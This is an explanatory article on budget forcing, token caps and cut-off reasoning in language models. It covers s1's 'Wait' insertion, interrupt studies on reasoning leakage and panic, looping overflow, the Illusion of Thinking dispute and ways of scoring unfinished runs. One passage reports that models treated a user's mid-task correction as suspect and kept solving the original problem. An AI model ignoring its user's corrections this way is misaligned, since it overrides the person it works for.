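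After each solution, the program stops if one answer is clearly ahead. Otherwise it asks for another solution, unless recent solutions have brought few new answers. In that case, it uses the remaining tokens to have the model compare the existing answers in pairs. With 4,000 tokens per problem, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, averaged 60.5 percent across four benchmarks with this program, compared with 58.6 percent with a method that decides only when to stop generating solutions.

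The check ensures that the total never exceeds the budget, but the answer may still be wrong or missing. If too little of the budget remains for another solution and the program hasn't begun comparing, it returns the most common answer so far, or nothing if no solution contained an answer it could read. A solution can still be truncated when the total is within budget, because each solution has its own cap of 1,024 tokens. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Two reviews of the same lease will hardly ever have the same wording, so the program couldn't tell whether they agree.

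## How does budget forcing end or prolong a model's reasoning?

A rule for when to stop reasoning is only useful if something can make the model stop. Budget forcing does this with software that edits the reasoning trace as the model writes it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced the method in *s1* (January 2025), while looking for the simplest way to build a reasoning model.

A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each from the text so far. A special token, the end-of-thinking marker, closes the trace. Nothing in the text records who wrote a token, so if the software inserts the marker, the model goes on to the answer just as if it had finished. The procedure is:

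1. Count the tokens in the trace as the model writes them.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, insert the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then answers.
3. If the model writes the marker before it has reasoned for as long as the developer wants, remove the marker and add "Wait". The model then continues its trace.
4. Otherwise, leave the marker alone.

In one example, the model had to count the r's in "raspberry". It counted two and produced the marker that ends its reasoning. The software replaced the marker with "Wait", and the model reread the question, counted again and answered three.

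### What s1 tested

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496 they drew 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Only 53.6 percent of the chosen answers were right, which they accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

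The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0 percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, compared with 26.7 percent for the original Qwen model. Budget forcing raised this to 56.7 percent, which is two more problems solved, so most of the improvement on AIME came from training. Budget forcing also raised scores from 56.6 to 59.6 percent on 198 PhD-level science questions and from 92.6 to 93.0 percent on 500 competition problems.

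The model needed four "Waits" to reach 56.7 percent. The gains had levelled off by six, and removing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference on AIME. With two forced continuations, the model scored 53.3 percent with "Wait" and 50.0 percent with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all, a difference of one problem.

A week later, the team retrained the model on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without budget forcing, the new version scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 50.0 percent on AIME 2025. Adding "Wait" once or twice changed neither score, though adding it twice raised the science score from 60.6 to 63.6 percent.

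### Told or forced

A developer could also tell the model its budget. To test this, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of the model on prompts such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", then ran it on AIME 2024 with and without forcing.

| Budget in the prompt | Average trace, told only | Score, told only | Average trace, told and forced | Score, told and forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
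| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

The model wrote traces of about the same length regardless of its budget. Forcing kept it within the limit without reducing accuracy at budgets of 2,048 tokens or more. At 1,024 tokens, forcing cut the number of problems solved from eight to one.

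Coarser instructions didn't work much better. When the prompt set a number of steps, the model wrote longer steps if it was given fewer, and it sometimes counted past zero to "-1 steps left". When asked for a short amount of thinking, it averaged 8,033 tokens, more than the 6,109 it averaged when the prompt didn't mention length.

DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the prompt gave R1 a budget of between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and told it to take the budget "very seriously". R1 did not keep to the budget, and its accuracy did not correlate with the budget's size. Both models date from early 2025, and researchers have since trained others to control their output length.

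### Ways to end a trace

Developers have tried several ways of closing a trace, which differ in what they let the model know.

| Ending | What the software does | What the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Bare marker | Inserts the marker at the limit, even in mid-sentence | Reasoning that breaks off for no stated reason |
| "Final Answer" prefix | Inserts the marker and then these words | A cue to give the result at once |
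| Closing sentence | Adds a sentence such as "Time is up", then the marker | That the reasoning had to stop |
| Next line break | Lets the model finish its line, within a set number of extra tokens | Reasoning that ends at a natural break |
| Gradual push | Makes the marker more and more likely, then inserts it | Nothing about the limit |

When a trace exceeds its budget, vLLM, a program for running open models, ends it by forcing only the end-of-thinking tokens. This can make the model less accurate than it would be with reasoning switched off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on questions about images and video, cutting each trace at several points without telling the model its budget. At a budget of zero, the model got its usual reasoning prompt and an empty trace. Where that prompt differed from the one for answering directly, as it did for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy was 2.0 to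 6.4 points lower than with reasoning switched off.

A short message explaining why the reasoning is ending can prevent much of the accuracy loss from cutting it off. In *Handle reasoning budget*, pwilkin (2026) added budget forcing to llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, and tried it on a coding test with Qwen3.5 9B. The model scored about 93 percent with full reasoning and 88 percent with none. With budgets of 400 or 1,000 tokens, it scored about 89 percent when a message said that the budget was exceeded and the model needed to answer, and 79 percent without the message. This was one developer's early test of one model.

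*REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts by writing code, used a first-person message that begins "Time is up" and then states that the model needs to give its final answer from what it has considered so far. Because the message appears in the model's own reasoning, it reads like the model's decision to finish.

NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* shows developers how to add "Final answer:" after the marker. The prefix makes the result easy to find but discourages the model from finishing its working in the answer. In tests by Yan, Liu and Wang, that restriction more than halved a small model's score.

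To let NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 finish its sentence, the software waits for the next line break before inserting the end-of-thinking marker, according to a passage from the model's report quoted in the discussion of pwilkin's change. If no line break comes within 500 tokens of the budget, the software inserts the marker anyway. PaddlePaddle's FastDeploy software instead forces a line break, then the marker, and lets the developer add a stop sentence.

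Such details matter because models associate particular tokens with starting or stopping reasoning. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that "Okay" at the start of a trace triggers reasoning, while the line breaks after the end-of-thinking marker suppress it. A llama.cpp user found that a small Qwen model sometimes kept reasoning in its answer unless the closing message ended with a line break.

**Gradual push.** *Limiting Qwen 3's Thinking* (2025), a blog post with code, tries to make the marker more likely once the model has used 95 percent of its budget. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the code nearly doubles the marker's score. This raises a positive score but lowers a negative one, so it can make the marker less likely. In all three of the post's examples, the trace still breaks off in the middle of a sentence or a sum.

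Even a push in the right direction tends to act late. Adding *b* to a token's score multiplies its odds by e^*b*. If the marker has a one-in-a-million chance at some point in a sentence, adding 7 raises that chance to only about 0.1 percent, while adding 14 raises it to about 55 percent. A bonus that grows steadily therefore has almost no effect for most of its run, then makes the marker likely within a few tokens. This fits pwilkin's account of what other people found when they tried it, which was that the push had no effect up to a certain point and then the model stopped abruptly, making it "a delayed hard budget".

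### What open-weight models support

Budget forcing needs a model that can answer from an unfinished trace. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 was not specifically trained to do this but learned it from training on a mixture of examples with full traces and examples with empty ones.

Some of the smaller Qwen models have to be forced to stop reasoning. In tests reported in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning indefinitely on some prompts and, without a cap, scored close to zero. Qwen published no recommended limit for these versions, so the testers chose 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the small models had too little reinforcement learning on their own output, since the larger ones stop much more reliably.

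The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply, reports that GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high reasoning levels, while Nemotron models can take a budget in the prompt template. Many other models only let the user switch reasoning on or off.

### A warning before the cutoff

In llama.cpp, the closing message arrives at exactly the moment the budget runs out. Five days after the developers merged the feature, a user asked for an earlier warning in ggml-org's *Feature Request* (2026), and set out three options:

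- insert the message some tokens before the limit
- set aside a separate allowance for a conclusion
- make the marker more likely as the budget runs low

pwilkin's figures suggest that a message at the limit is better than plain truncation, since it came with a score ten points higher. The user argued that the model has no tokens left in which to act on the message, but it can still do so when it writes its answer. s1 compared phrases for prolonging a trace, so that comparison is not evidence for wrapping up before the cut, although the request cites s1 for that.

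A warning could still help a model pull together several half-finished lines of reasoning. zeel2104 (2026), in *common*, wrote code for the second option. When the reasoning allowance runs out, the software inserts the message, gives the model a fixed number of tokens to conclude, and forces the marker only if the model hasn't written it by then. As of May 2026, zeel2104 still had to resolve conflicts between the proposed code and other changes to the program.

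There is little evidence yet on how much such a warning helps. *Benchmarking MindControl*, an anonymous blog post, reports that early nudges to wrap up halved Qwen3.6-27B's token use on one coding test without worsening its results.

### Does more reasoning help?

Models often answer more accurately when they can reason for longer before the cutoff. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of compressed models, the uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B solved 74.2 percent of competition problems when forced to answer after about 1,000 tokens, and 90.0 percent after about 16,000. But one heavily compressed version peaked at 36.6 percent with 4,000 tokens and fell to 28.8 percent with 16,000.

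Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on the task, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on 1,000 short factual questions, and longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for any model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini also made up more answers as their reasoning grew longer.

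None of this shows that a model benefits when software makes it continue after it has tried to stop. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the two effects and concluded that the rising curve in s1 comes mostly from cutting traces short. If a model normally needs 6,000 tokens, a cutoff at 2,000 loses some right answers and one at 4,000 loses fewer. The curve then rises with length, but only towards the score the model would have reached anyway. (A model that never stops is an exception, since a cutoff gives it an answer it wouldn't otherwise have.)

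Wu also added "Wait" to the finished responses of five models on AIME 2024. s1's accuracy rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after another. Most answers didn't change. A distilled R1 model (a smaller model trained on R1's output) gave the same answer after the first "Wait" 98.9 percent of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8 percent.

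### When extra reasoning lowers accuracy

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed forced reasoning much further. They tested three distilled R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on school maths, competition problems and AIME 2024. In one experiment they repeatedly replaced the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait". In another they forced every trace to the same exact length, which they varied from 256 to 16,384 tokens.

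With repeated "Waits", accuracy rose and then fell. On school maths, the smallest model scored 82.2 percent with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980. On the competition problems, its accuracy rose about 1.5 points from 83.2 percent, then fell to 78.3 percent.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this by the spread of the model's answers. Suppose that answers lie along a line, with the model's average answer a distance *d* from the best one. Let *v* be the variance of the model's answers and *s*² the variance of the bell curve that scores them. The expected score is then

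1 / √(2π(*s*² + *v*)) × exp(−*d*² / (2(*s*² + *v*)))

More spread helps the model reach the right answer at first, but beyond a certain point it scatters the answers too widely. The score is highest when *s*² + *v* = *d*². If *d*² is smaller than *s*², the model is already close enough to the right answer that any extra spread lowers the score.

As a check, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, or spread. On school maths, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They call the early gains an illusion because, in their view, the model is only guessing more widely. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the later decline, because a model that rechecks its work and corrects some mistakes will also give more varied answers. Whatever the reason for the gains, a user who asks once is better off with an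 87.3 percent chance of a right answer than with an 82.2 percent chance.

Instead of prolonging one trace with repeated "Waits", Ghosal and colleagues propose spending the same number of tokens on several separate traces and taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per school maths problem, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10 points above its normal score, whereas repeated "Waits" lowered it by about 12. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded that one long trace works better than voting, but they compared s1-32B with votes from the Qwen model it was built on, so their result partly reflects s1-32B's extra training. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same model, though none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

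### A learned replacement for "Wait"

The choice of word may be part of the problem. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, added a new token to the same three distilled models and used reinforcement learning to train its internal representation. They started from the representation of "Wait" and left the rest of each model unchanged. They rewarded correct answers and use of the required format.

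With up to three forced continuations, the smallest model's accuracy on school maths rose from 78.1 percent to 80.1 percent with "Wait" and to 83.7 percent with the learned token. The 8-billion-parameter model improved more, from 78.4 percent to 84.9 percent with "Wait" and to 93.8 percent with the learned token. On AIME 2024, the learned token raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.7 to 41.3 percent, but the other two models gained less than a point. A few forced continuations can therefore help these models on easier problems, consistent with the early rise that Ghosal and colleagues found.

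The results depended heavily on the grading method, and much of what looked like better reasoning was better formatting. When Ringel and colleagues counted only answers in the required format, the smallest model seemed to improve from 66.0 to 80.9 percent with the learned token and to fall to 62.9 percent with "Wait". They then had another model check the answers in the wrong format, which produced the lower gains above and turned the apparent loss from "Wait" into a gain.

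### A counter is not a judge

Muennighoff and colleagues measure control as the share of test runs that stay within their token limits. Budget forcing scores 100 percent, compared with 40 percent for telling the model its budget. This measure doesn't include accuracy, and with a forced limit of 1,024 tokens, the model stayed within the limit but solved only one of 30 problems.

The software counts tokens regardless of their content, so it can cut off a model one line before the solution or add "Wait" to a trace that has already reached the right answer. In one of Ringel and colleagues' comparisons on school maths, the learned token turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 7 percent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in about 2 percent. This is a net gain, but counting tokens can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires a stopping rule based on the state of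 the reasoning, such as a tested certainty threshold, which budget forcing can then carry out.

Budget forcing guarantees even less when the model has to act. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models played a game about a bomb. When Qwen-3.8-Flash could use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of none, losses to timeouts fell from 75 to 41 out of 216 games, but losses to wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. The success rate rose from 20.4 to 30.6 percent, and reached 59.7 percent with no cap on reasoning.

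An answer can also be in the right format without reflecting the evidence. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* includes a test in which Qwen3 8B never finished its reasoning within 2,048 tokens, yet gave a valid choice every time the software closed the trace. When the evidence was a history of past results, the model's chance of choosing to expand its hypothesis set stayed below 4 percent at every budget, whether or not expansion was warranted by the history.

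### Why the reader may not know

*Limiting Qwen 3’s Thinking* gives examples of forced answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The prompt asked for the square root of 2,722, which is about 52.17, and requested the answer alone. With no reasoning, the model answered 52.18. When its reasoning was cut off after 100 or 300 tokens, it answered 2722, the number in the question. After 600 tokens, it answered 53.122, having wrongly calculated 53 squared as 2,709. Nothing in the wrong answers showed that the software had interrupted the reasoning.

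A bare end-of-thinking marker doesn't indicate to the model that its reasoning was cut short, because the same token ends a finished trace. A closing sentence does indicate that time ran out, but it is in the trace, which the user often can't see, and nothing requires the model to repeat it in the answer. A "Final Answer" prefix or an instruction to give only the result also leaves little room for a caveat. In s1's forced runs at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with about 700 when the model stopped by itself.

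The usual check for truncation may not detect that the software cut off the reasoning trace. The model still finishes its answer normally, so a program that looks only at how the answer ended will find nothing wrong. The software has a record of inserting the marker that ended the trace, and a developer can use that record to add a notice to the reply or run the question again with a larger budget.

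## What do tests of cut-off reasoning show?

A forced answer often looks like any other, so its text seldom shows how the cut affected it. A better method is to let the model finish, cut the same trace at several points and compare the answers. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) did this with open models from five families in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* Their main results are for Qwen3-8B, Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort.

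The models worked on 500 school maths problems, 500 competition problems, the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025, and recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Because there are few AIME problems, each model tried each one 16 times. Wu and colleagues recorded the full trace for each problem, cut it at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, and had the model continue from there.

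The tests used two kinds of interrupt. A hard interrupt closed the reasoning trace, either with the end-of-thinking marker alone or with the marker and an instruction to answer immediately in the required format. A soft interrupt left the trace open and added a first-person note that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, but it didn't limit how much longer the model could reason. In both cases, the system prompt included a warning that the user might interrupt.

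After a hard interrupt, accuracy mostly rose the later the cut came, as with an anytime algorithm. Wu and colleagues grouped AIME problems by the length of the full trace and found that most of the loss was on problems with mid-length traces. The shortest group lost almost nothing for three of the models, and the longest lost little because the models usually failed those problems anyway.

### Reasoning leakage

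Closing the trace doesn't always stop the reasoning. On AIME and the programming problems, models whose reasoning was cut off early often wrote longer answers than after full reasoning, up to ten times as long. They were still working on the problem in the part of the reply meant for the user. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

When the model had to use the answer format immediately, its maths answers became shorter but less accurate. Its programming answers changed little, because a model can keep reasoning in a program's comments. In one example, the program had to decide which roads in a network were essential to the shortest route. The model wrote the code for measuring distances, then wrote "So I'm stuck again" in the comments as it worked through one failed condition after another.

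Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4 years old, Ben is twice Chris's age and Caroline is three times Ben's. When forced to answer early, the model put 12 in the answer box. It then worked through the problem step by step, reached the correct answer, 24, and put that in a second box. A grading program would mark this reply right if it read the last box and wrong if it read the first, and a user in a hurry would probably have taken 12 as the answer.

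Leakage makes the usual charts of accuracy against reasoning length misleading, because they leave out the answer's tokens on the assumption that answers are short and roughly constant in length. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens and then writes a 5,000-token answer uses as many tokens as one that reasons for 5,500 and answers in 500, but the chart shows the first model using less than a fifth as many.

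Leakage is also a reason to reserve more tokens for the answer. Under a real output cap, the leaked reasoning could be cut off too, and the user might get several paragraphs of working but no result.

### Panic

Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generally wrote less when asked to hurry, while Magistral changed little. When the request came at the 90 percent mark, the model sometimes spent more tokens considering it than it would have needed to finish. Accuracy held up on the easier maths but fell by as much as 30 percent on AIME and LiveCodeBench, mainly because of what Wu and colleagues call panic.

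A run counts as panic if the model closes its reasoning after using less than 1 percent of the room left in its context, which is under 300 tokens when 30,000 remain. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5 percent of runs when the request came at the 30 percent mark and in 4.6 percent when it came at the 90 percent mark. On LiveCodeBench, its rate never went above 8.3 percent. In one comparison, the larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 52.8 percent of runs against 30.7 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

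The 1 percent threshold is arbitrary, but values between 0.5 and 2 percent gave nearly the same rates, and its classifications matched human labels on 90 percent of 50 runs. The threshold measures only how soon the model stopped, so a model that was already 200 tokens from the end of its trace would count as panicking even if it finished normally. The rates for late requests may therefore be a little high.

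In one AIME problem, a player picks four numbers out of ten, and the task is to find the probability that she wins the grand prize, given that she has won some prize. GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of those wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. When the request to hurry arrived, the model wrote that it had everything it needed, closed the trace, set out the solution under headings and gave 1/105. With a few more tokens for checking, it would probably have caught its mistake in the last division.

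Wu and colleagues give two figures for the share of the harm caused by panic. A figure caption attributes over 90 percent of new errors to it when the request to hurry comes at the 30 percent mark, while the main text attributes up to 80 percent of the "performance loss" to it. These can't be the same quantity, since "up to 80 percent" rules out 90, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. They could both be right if "performance loss" means the net drop in accuracy, which is the number of problems the model newly gets wrong minus the number it newly gets right. Suppose a request to hurry causes 20 new errors, 18 of them after panic, and 10 other panicked runs turn a wrong answer into a right one. Panic then accounts for 90 percent of the new errors (18 of 20) but 80 percent of the net loss (8 of 10). On either figure, most of the harm came from runs that stopped almost at once, rather than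 from runs that reasoned a bit faster and less carefully.

### Would shorter reasoning help?

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model copes better with a cut-off if it reasons compactly, since it gets further before the cut. They used Chain of Draft, which has the model keep each reasoning step very brief. With Qwen3-8B cut at 30 percent, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench. Panic on AIME rose from 3.8 to 13.1 percent of runs, and accuracy fell further than with ordinary reasoning.

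Another test interrupted models with a correction to the problem, which is closer to a user narrowing a task halfway through. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as suspect and kept solving the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice to say that the user had sent the update fixed this on the easier maths problems, but only partly on AIME and the programming problems.

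The study has limits that matter for token budgets. The researchers interrupted each run once, at a fixed share of a trace whose full length they already knew. A real cap falls at a fixed number of tokens, so it cuts long traces at an earlier stage than short ones. Wu and colleagues regrouped the AIME results by absolute length and found the same general pattern. The tasks were all maths and code, with no tools. Companies with closed models don't let outsiders edit a trace, so for GPT-5.4 Mini the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning and had the model write its reasoning in the reply. They saw leakage and panic there too, but they don't treat this as a test of how the model normally reasons. They didn't try to fix these problems through training.

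### Runs that never reach an answer

All of this assumes that the trace would have ended by itself, but some traces never do. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models 32,000 tokens per task on six sets of programming problems. They recorded an overflow whenever a model used the whole budget without closing its trace.

On simple functions, most models rarely overflowed, although OpenReason-7B, a small NVIDIA model, did so on 27.7 percent of tasks. On harder problems, several models overflowed more than half the time. The length of the program they had to write doesn't explain this, because some models also overflowed often when they only had to find an input that produces a given output, which takes a few tokens to write. Larger models overflowed less often. On the easier sets, Qwen3-32B almost never overflowed, while Qwen3-8B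 overflowed much more often.

Twist and colleagues found a loop in 94 percent of the overflowing runs, defining a loop as a passage that repeats at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. Among runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99 percent had no loop. Length is therefore poor evidence that a model is stuck, but repetition is very good evidence, and software can check for it without understanding the problem.

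Overflow also distorts comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning. A model that overflows on half its tasks can score better with reasoning switched off simply because it then answers all of them. When Twist and colleagues forced the trace to close at a chosen budget, CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 percentage points over its normal reasoning. They picked the best budget after seeing the results, so a developer could expect at most this gain. Reasoning did help where models managed to finish. It raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on another set of competition problems.

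Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, looked for the lowest token budget at which a model keeps at least 95 percent of its uncapped accuracy, both there and at every higher budget tested. For a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, this was 256 tokens, the lowest budget they tried, on both school maths and competition problems.

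I̶t would be a mistake to read this as showing that 256 tokens of reasoning are enough.

The budget limited only the reasoning trace, and Oladri and colleagues don't report how long the answers were, so the model may have continued reasoning in them. The range of uncertainty for the competition problems also covers the whole tested range, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Their uncapped score on those problems was 62.5 percent, while DeepSeek reported 92.8 percent for the same model on the full set. If the grading or the settings lost that many correct answers, that could also have flattened the curve.

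On 200 AIME problems, the same model closed its reasoning trace in 56.5 percent of runs, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5 percent of those runs were right. In the other 43.5 percent, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens. Oladri and colleagues scored 11.5 percent of these unfinished runs as right, and suspect that the model had memorised some old answers. The grader may also have inflated the score, because it used looser patterns when it found no boxed result and could have picked up a number the model hadn't given as its answer. On the 2025 AIME, none of the 19 unfinished runs were scored as right.

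The paper concludes that more tokens would not help the unfinished runs, but a test capped at 10,000 tokens can't establish that. The model solved 54.5 percent of the problems if unfinished runs count as failures, and would have solved 98 percent if all of them had eventually succeeded. The figure for a much larger budget is somewhere in between, probably nearer 54.5 percent if most of the unfinished runs were looping.

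The small Qwen models that had to be forced to stop have the same problem, but *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) doesn't report how often. All three teams mostly had the models pick the most likely token at every step, a setting that DeepSeek advises against for its R1 models because it can cause repetition. Their rates of unfinished runs may therefore be higher than users would see with the recommended settings.

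### Finishing and being right

A single accuracy figure combines how often a model finishes its reasoning with how often it is right when it does. *ThinkBit* separates the two for compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths. An answer counts only if the model closes its reasoning trace and gets the problem right, so the score is the share of traces closed multiplied by the accuracy on those traces.

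| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Traces closed | Right when closed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 99.2% | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Compressed, then recalibrated | 88.0% | 53.9% | 47.5% |
| Compressed, recalibrated and retrained | 69.6% | 61.7% | 43.0% |
| Compressed and retrained only | 57.2% | 64.5% | 37.0% |

Among the compressed versions, the one with the best score is the least accurate on the problems it finishes. This doesn't mean it is the worst at maths, because each version finishes a different set of problems, and one that finishes only the easy ones will look accurate.

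A comparison with Q2_K, another compressed file of the same model, avoids some of this difficulty. A recalibrated *ThinkBit* version scored 46.7 percent and Q2_K scored 41.9 percent. But the *ThinkBit* version finished 86 percent of its traces and Q2_K only 56 percent, and on traces that both finished, Q2_K was more accurate. When the researchers forced both versions to answer, the two tied. The *ThinkBit* version's higher score matters to someone who runs the models without budget forcing, because that person gets more answers, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

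### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known argument over unfinished runs began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

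Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the models approached that size, they wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving the models the solving procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude Opus listed as a co-author. Lawsen argued that the Tower of Hanoi lists were too long for the output limit and that models sometimes said they were stopping to keep the reply short. The simulator scored such a reply the same way as a wrong move. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs across a river, had no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but models still got zero for not solving it. When asked for a program that prints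 the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

The point about the river puzzle was correct. The point about length is easy to check, because *n* disks need at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The table assumes 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
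| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, no model could have listed the moves in 64,000 tokens, so a score of zero there isn't evidence about their reasoning. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where the list fits in the budget several times over. The first version of Lawsen's reply overestimated how fast the token count grows, and Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

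Another reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), accepted the faults in Apple's test but objected to the program as a substitute, because writing a program is a different skill from carrying out the moves one by one, and this program is in many textbooks. I think that objection holds, although a user who wants the puzzle solved would usually prefer the program.

Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the two disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time to keep each reply well below the output limit, and models still failed at around eight disks. On solvable river puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Truncation therefore explains part of the Tower of Hanoi collapse but not where it starts, and the river collapse occurred largely because the original test mistakenly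 included unsolvable puzzles.

Small errors explain some of the remaining failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time will complete 255 moves without a mistake in 77 percent of attempts, but 1,023 moves in only 36 percent. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make a steady, low error rate look like a sudden collapse. To keep errors from accumulating, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), had a small model make one move per request, with the procedure in the prompt and a vote on each move. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. This shows that long sequences of moves are achievable when the work is split up and checked, but not that one model could complete them in a single reply.

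None of these tests established why the traces got shorter. A model might give up on a puzzle it can't solve, or it might decline to write out the full list of moves because doing so would be tedious. These cases should be scored differently, but a simulator that checks only the moves can't distinguish them.

### How to score an unfinished run

A test should report at least four outcomes separately: right, wrong, abstained and unfinished.

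| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 5 | 35 |
| Abstained | 5 | 5 |
| Unfinished | 30 | 0 |

A and B both score 60 percent. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, A scores 55 and B scores 25. A higher token cap could raise A to as many as 90 right answers but wouldn't help B. However, A's users pay for 30 full budgets and get nothing, which may matter more to them than the errors do.

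An abstention needs its own row because the model has told the user something true that the user can act on. If the model instead gives the first hundred moves, says that it is stopping and explains the rest, it has done partial work, and the tester should decide before the test how much credit to give. The tester should also count replies that break off in the middle of the answer separately from those with no answer, since reserving more tokens for the answer might fix the first kind without any change to the reasoning.

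Before running a test, the tester should check that every problem has a solution and that a correct answer fits under the token cap. Running the test a second time with forced answers helps explain a gap between two models. If the gap disappears, as it did between the compressed Qwen files, the models differed in how often they finished under the cap. The tester should also report the cap, the sampling settings, and whether the grader accepts answers from unfinished traces.

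Token counts should cover both the trace and the answer, and include failed runs. Dividing total tokens by the number of right answers gives the tokens used per right answer, but averaging that figure across benchmarks can distort it. Llama-R1-8B, one of the models Twist and colleagues tested, wrote about 15,000 tokens per task and got about 29 percent right, or roughly 52,000 tokens per right answer. They report about 300,000 because they calculated the figure for each benchmark and then averaged the results, so the benchmarks where the model hardly ever succeeded dominate the average. With the best forced budget, the same calculation gives 61,000.

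## What happens when a model knows its budget is running low?

In most tests of cut-off reasoning, models have no running count of their remaining tokens, but some agents do get one. An agent with a count can skip a minor check or start its summary in time, but it may also give up too early or misjudge how many tokens it has left. The best-documented cases of both the benefits and the problems come from Anthropic's models.

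### A countdown only the model receives

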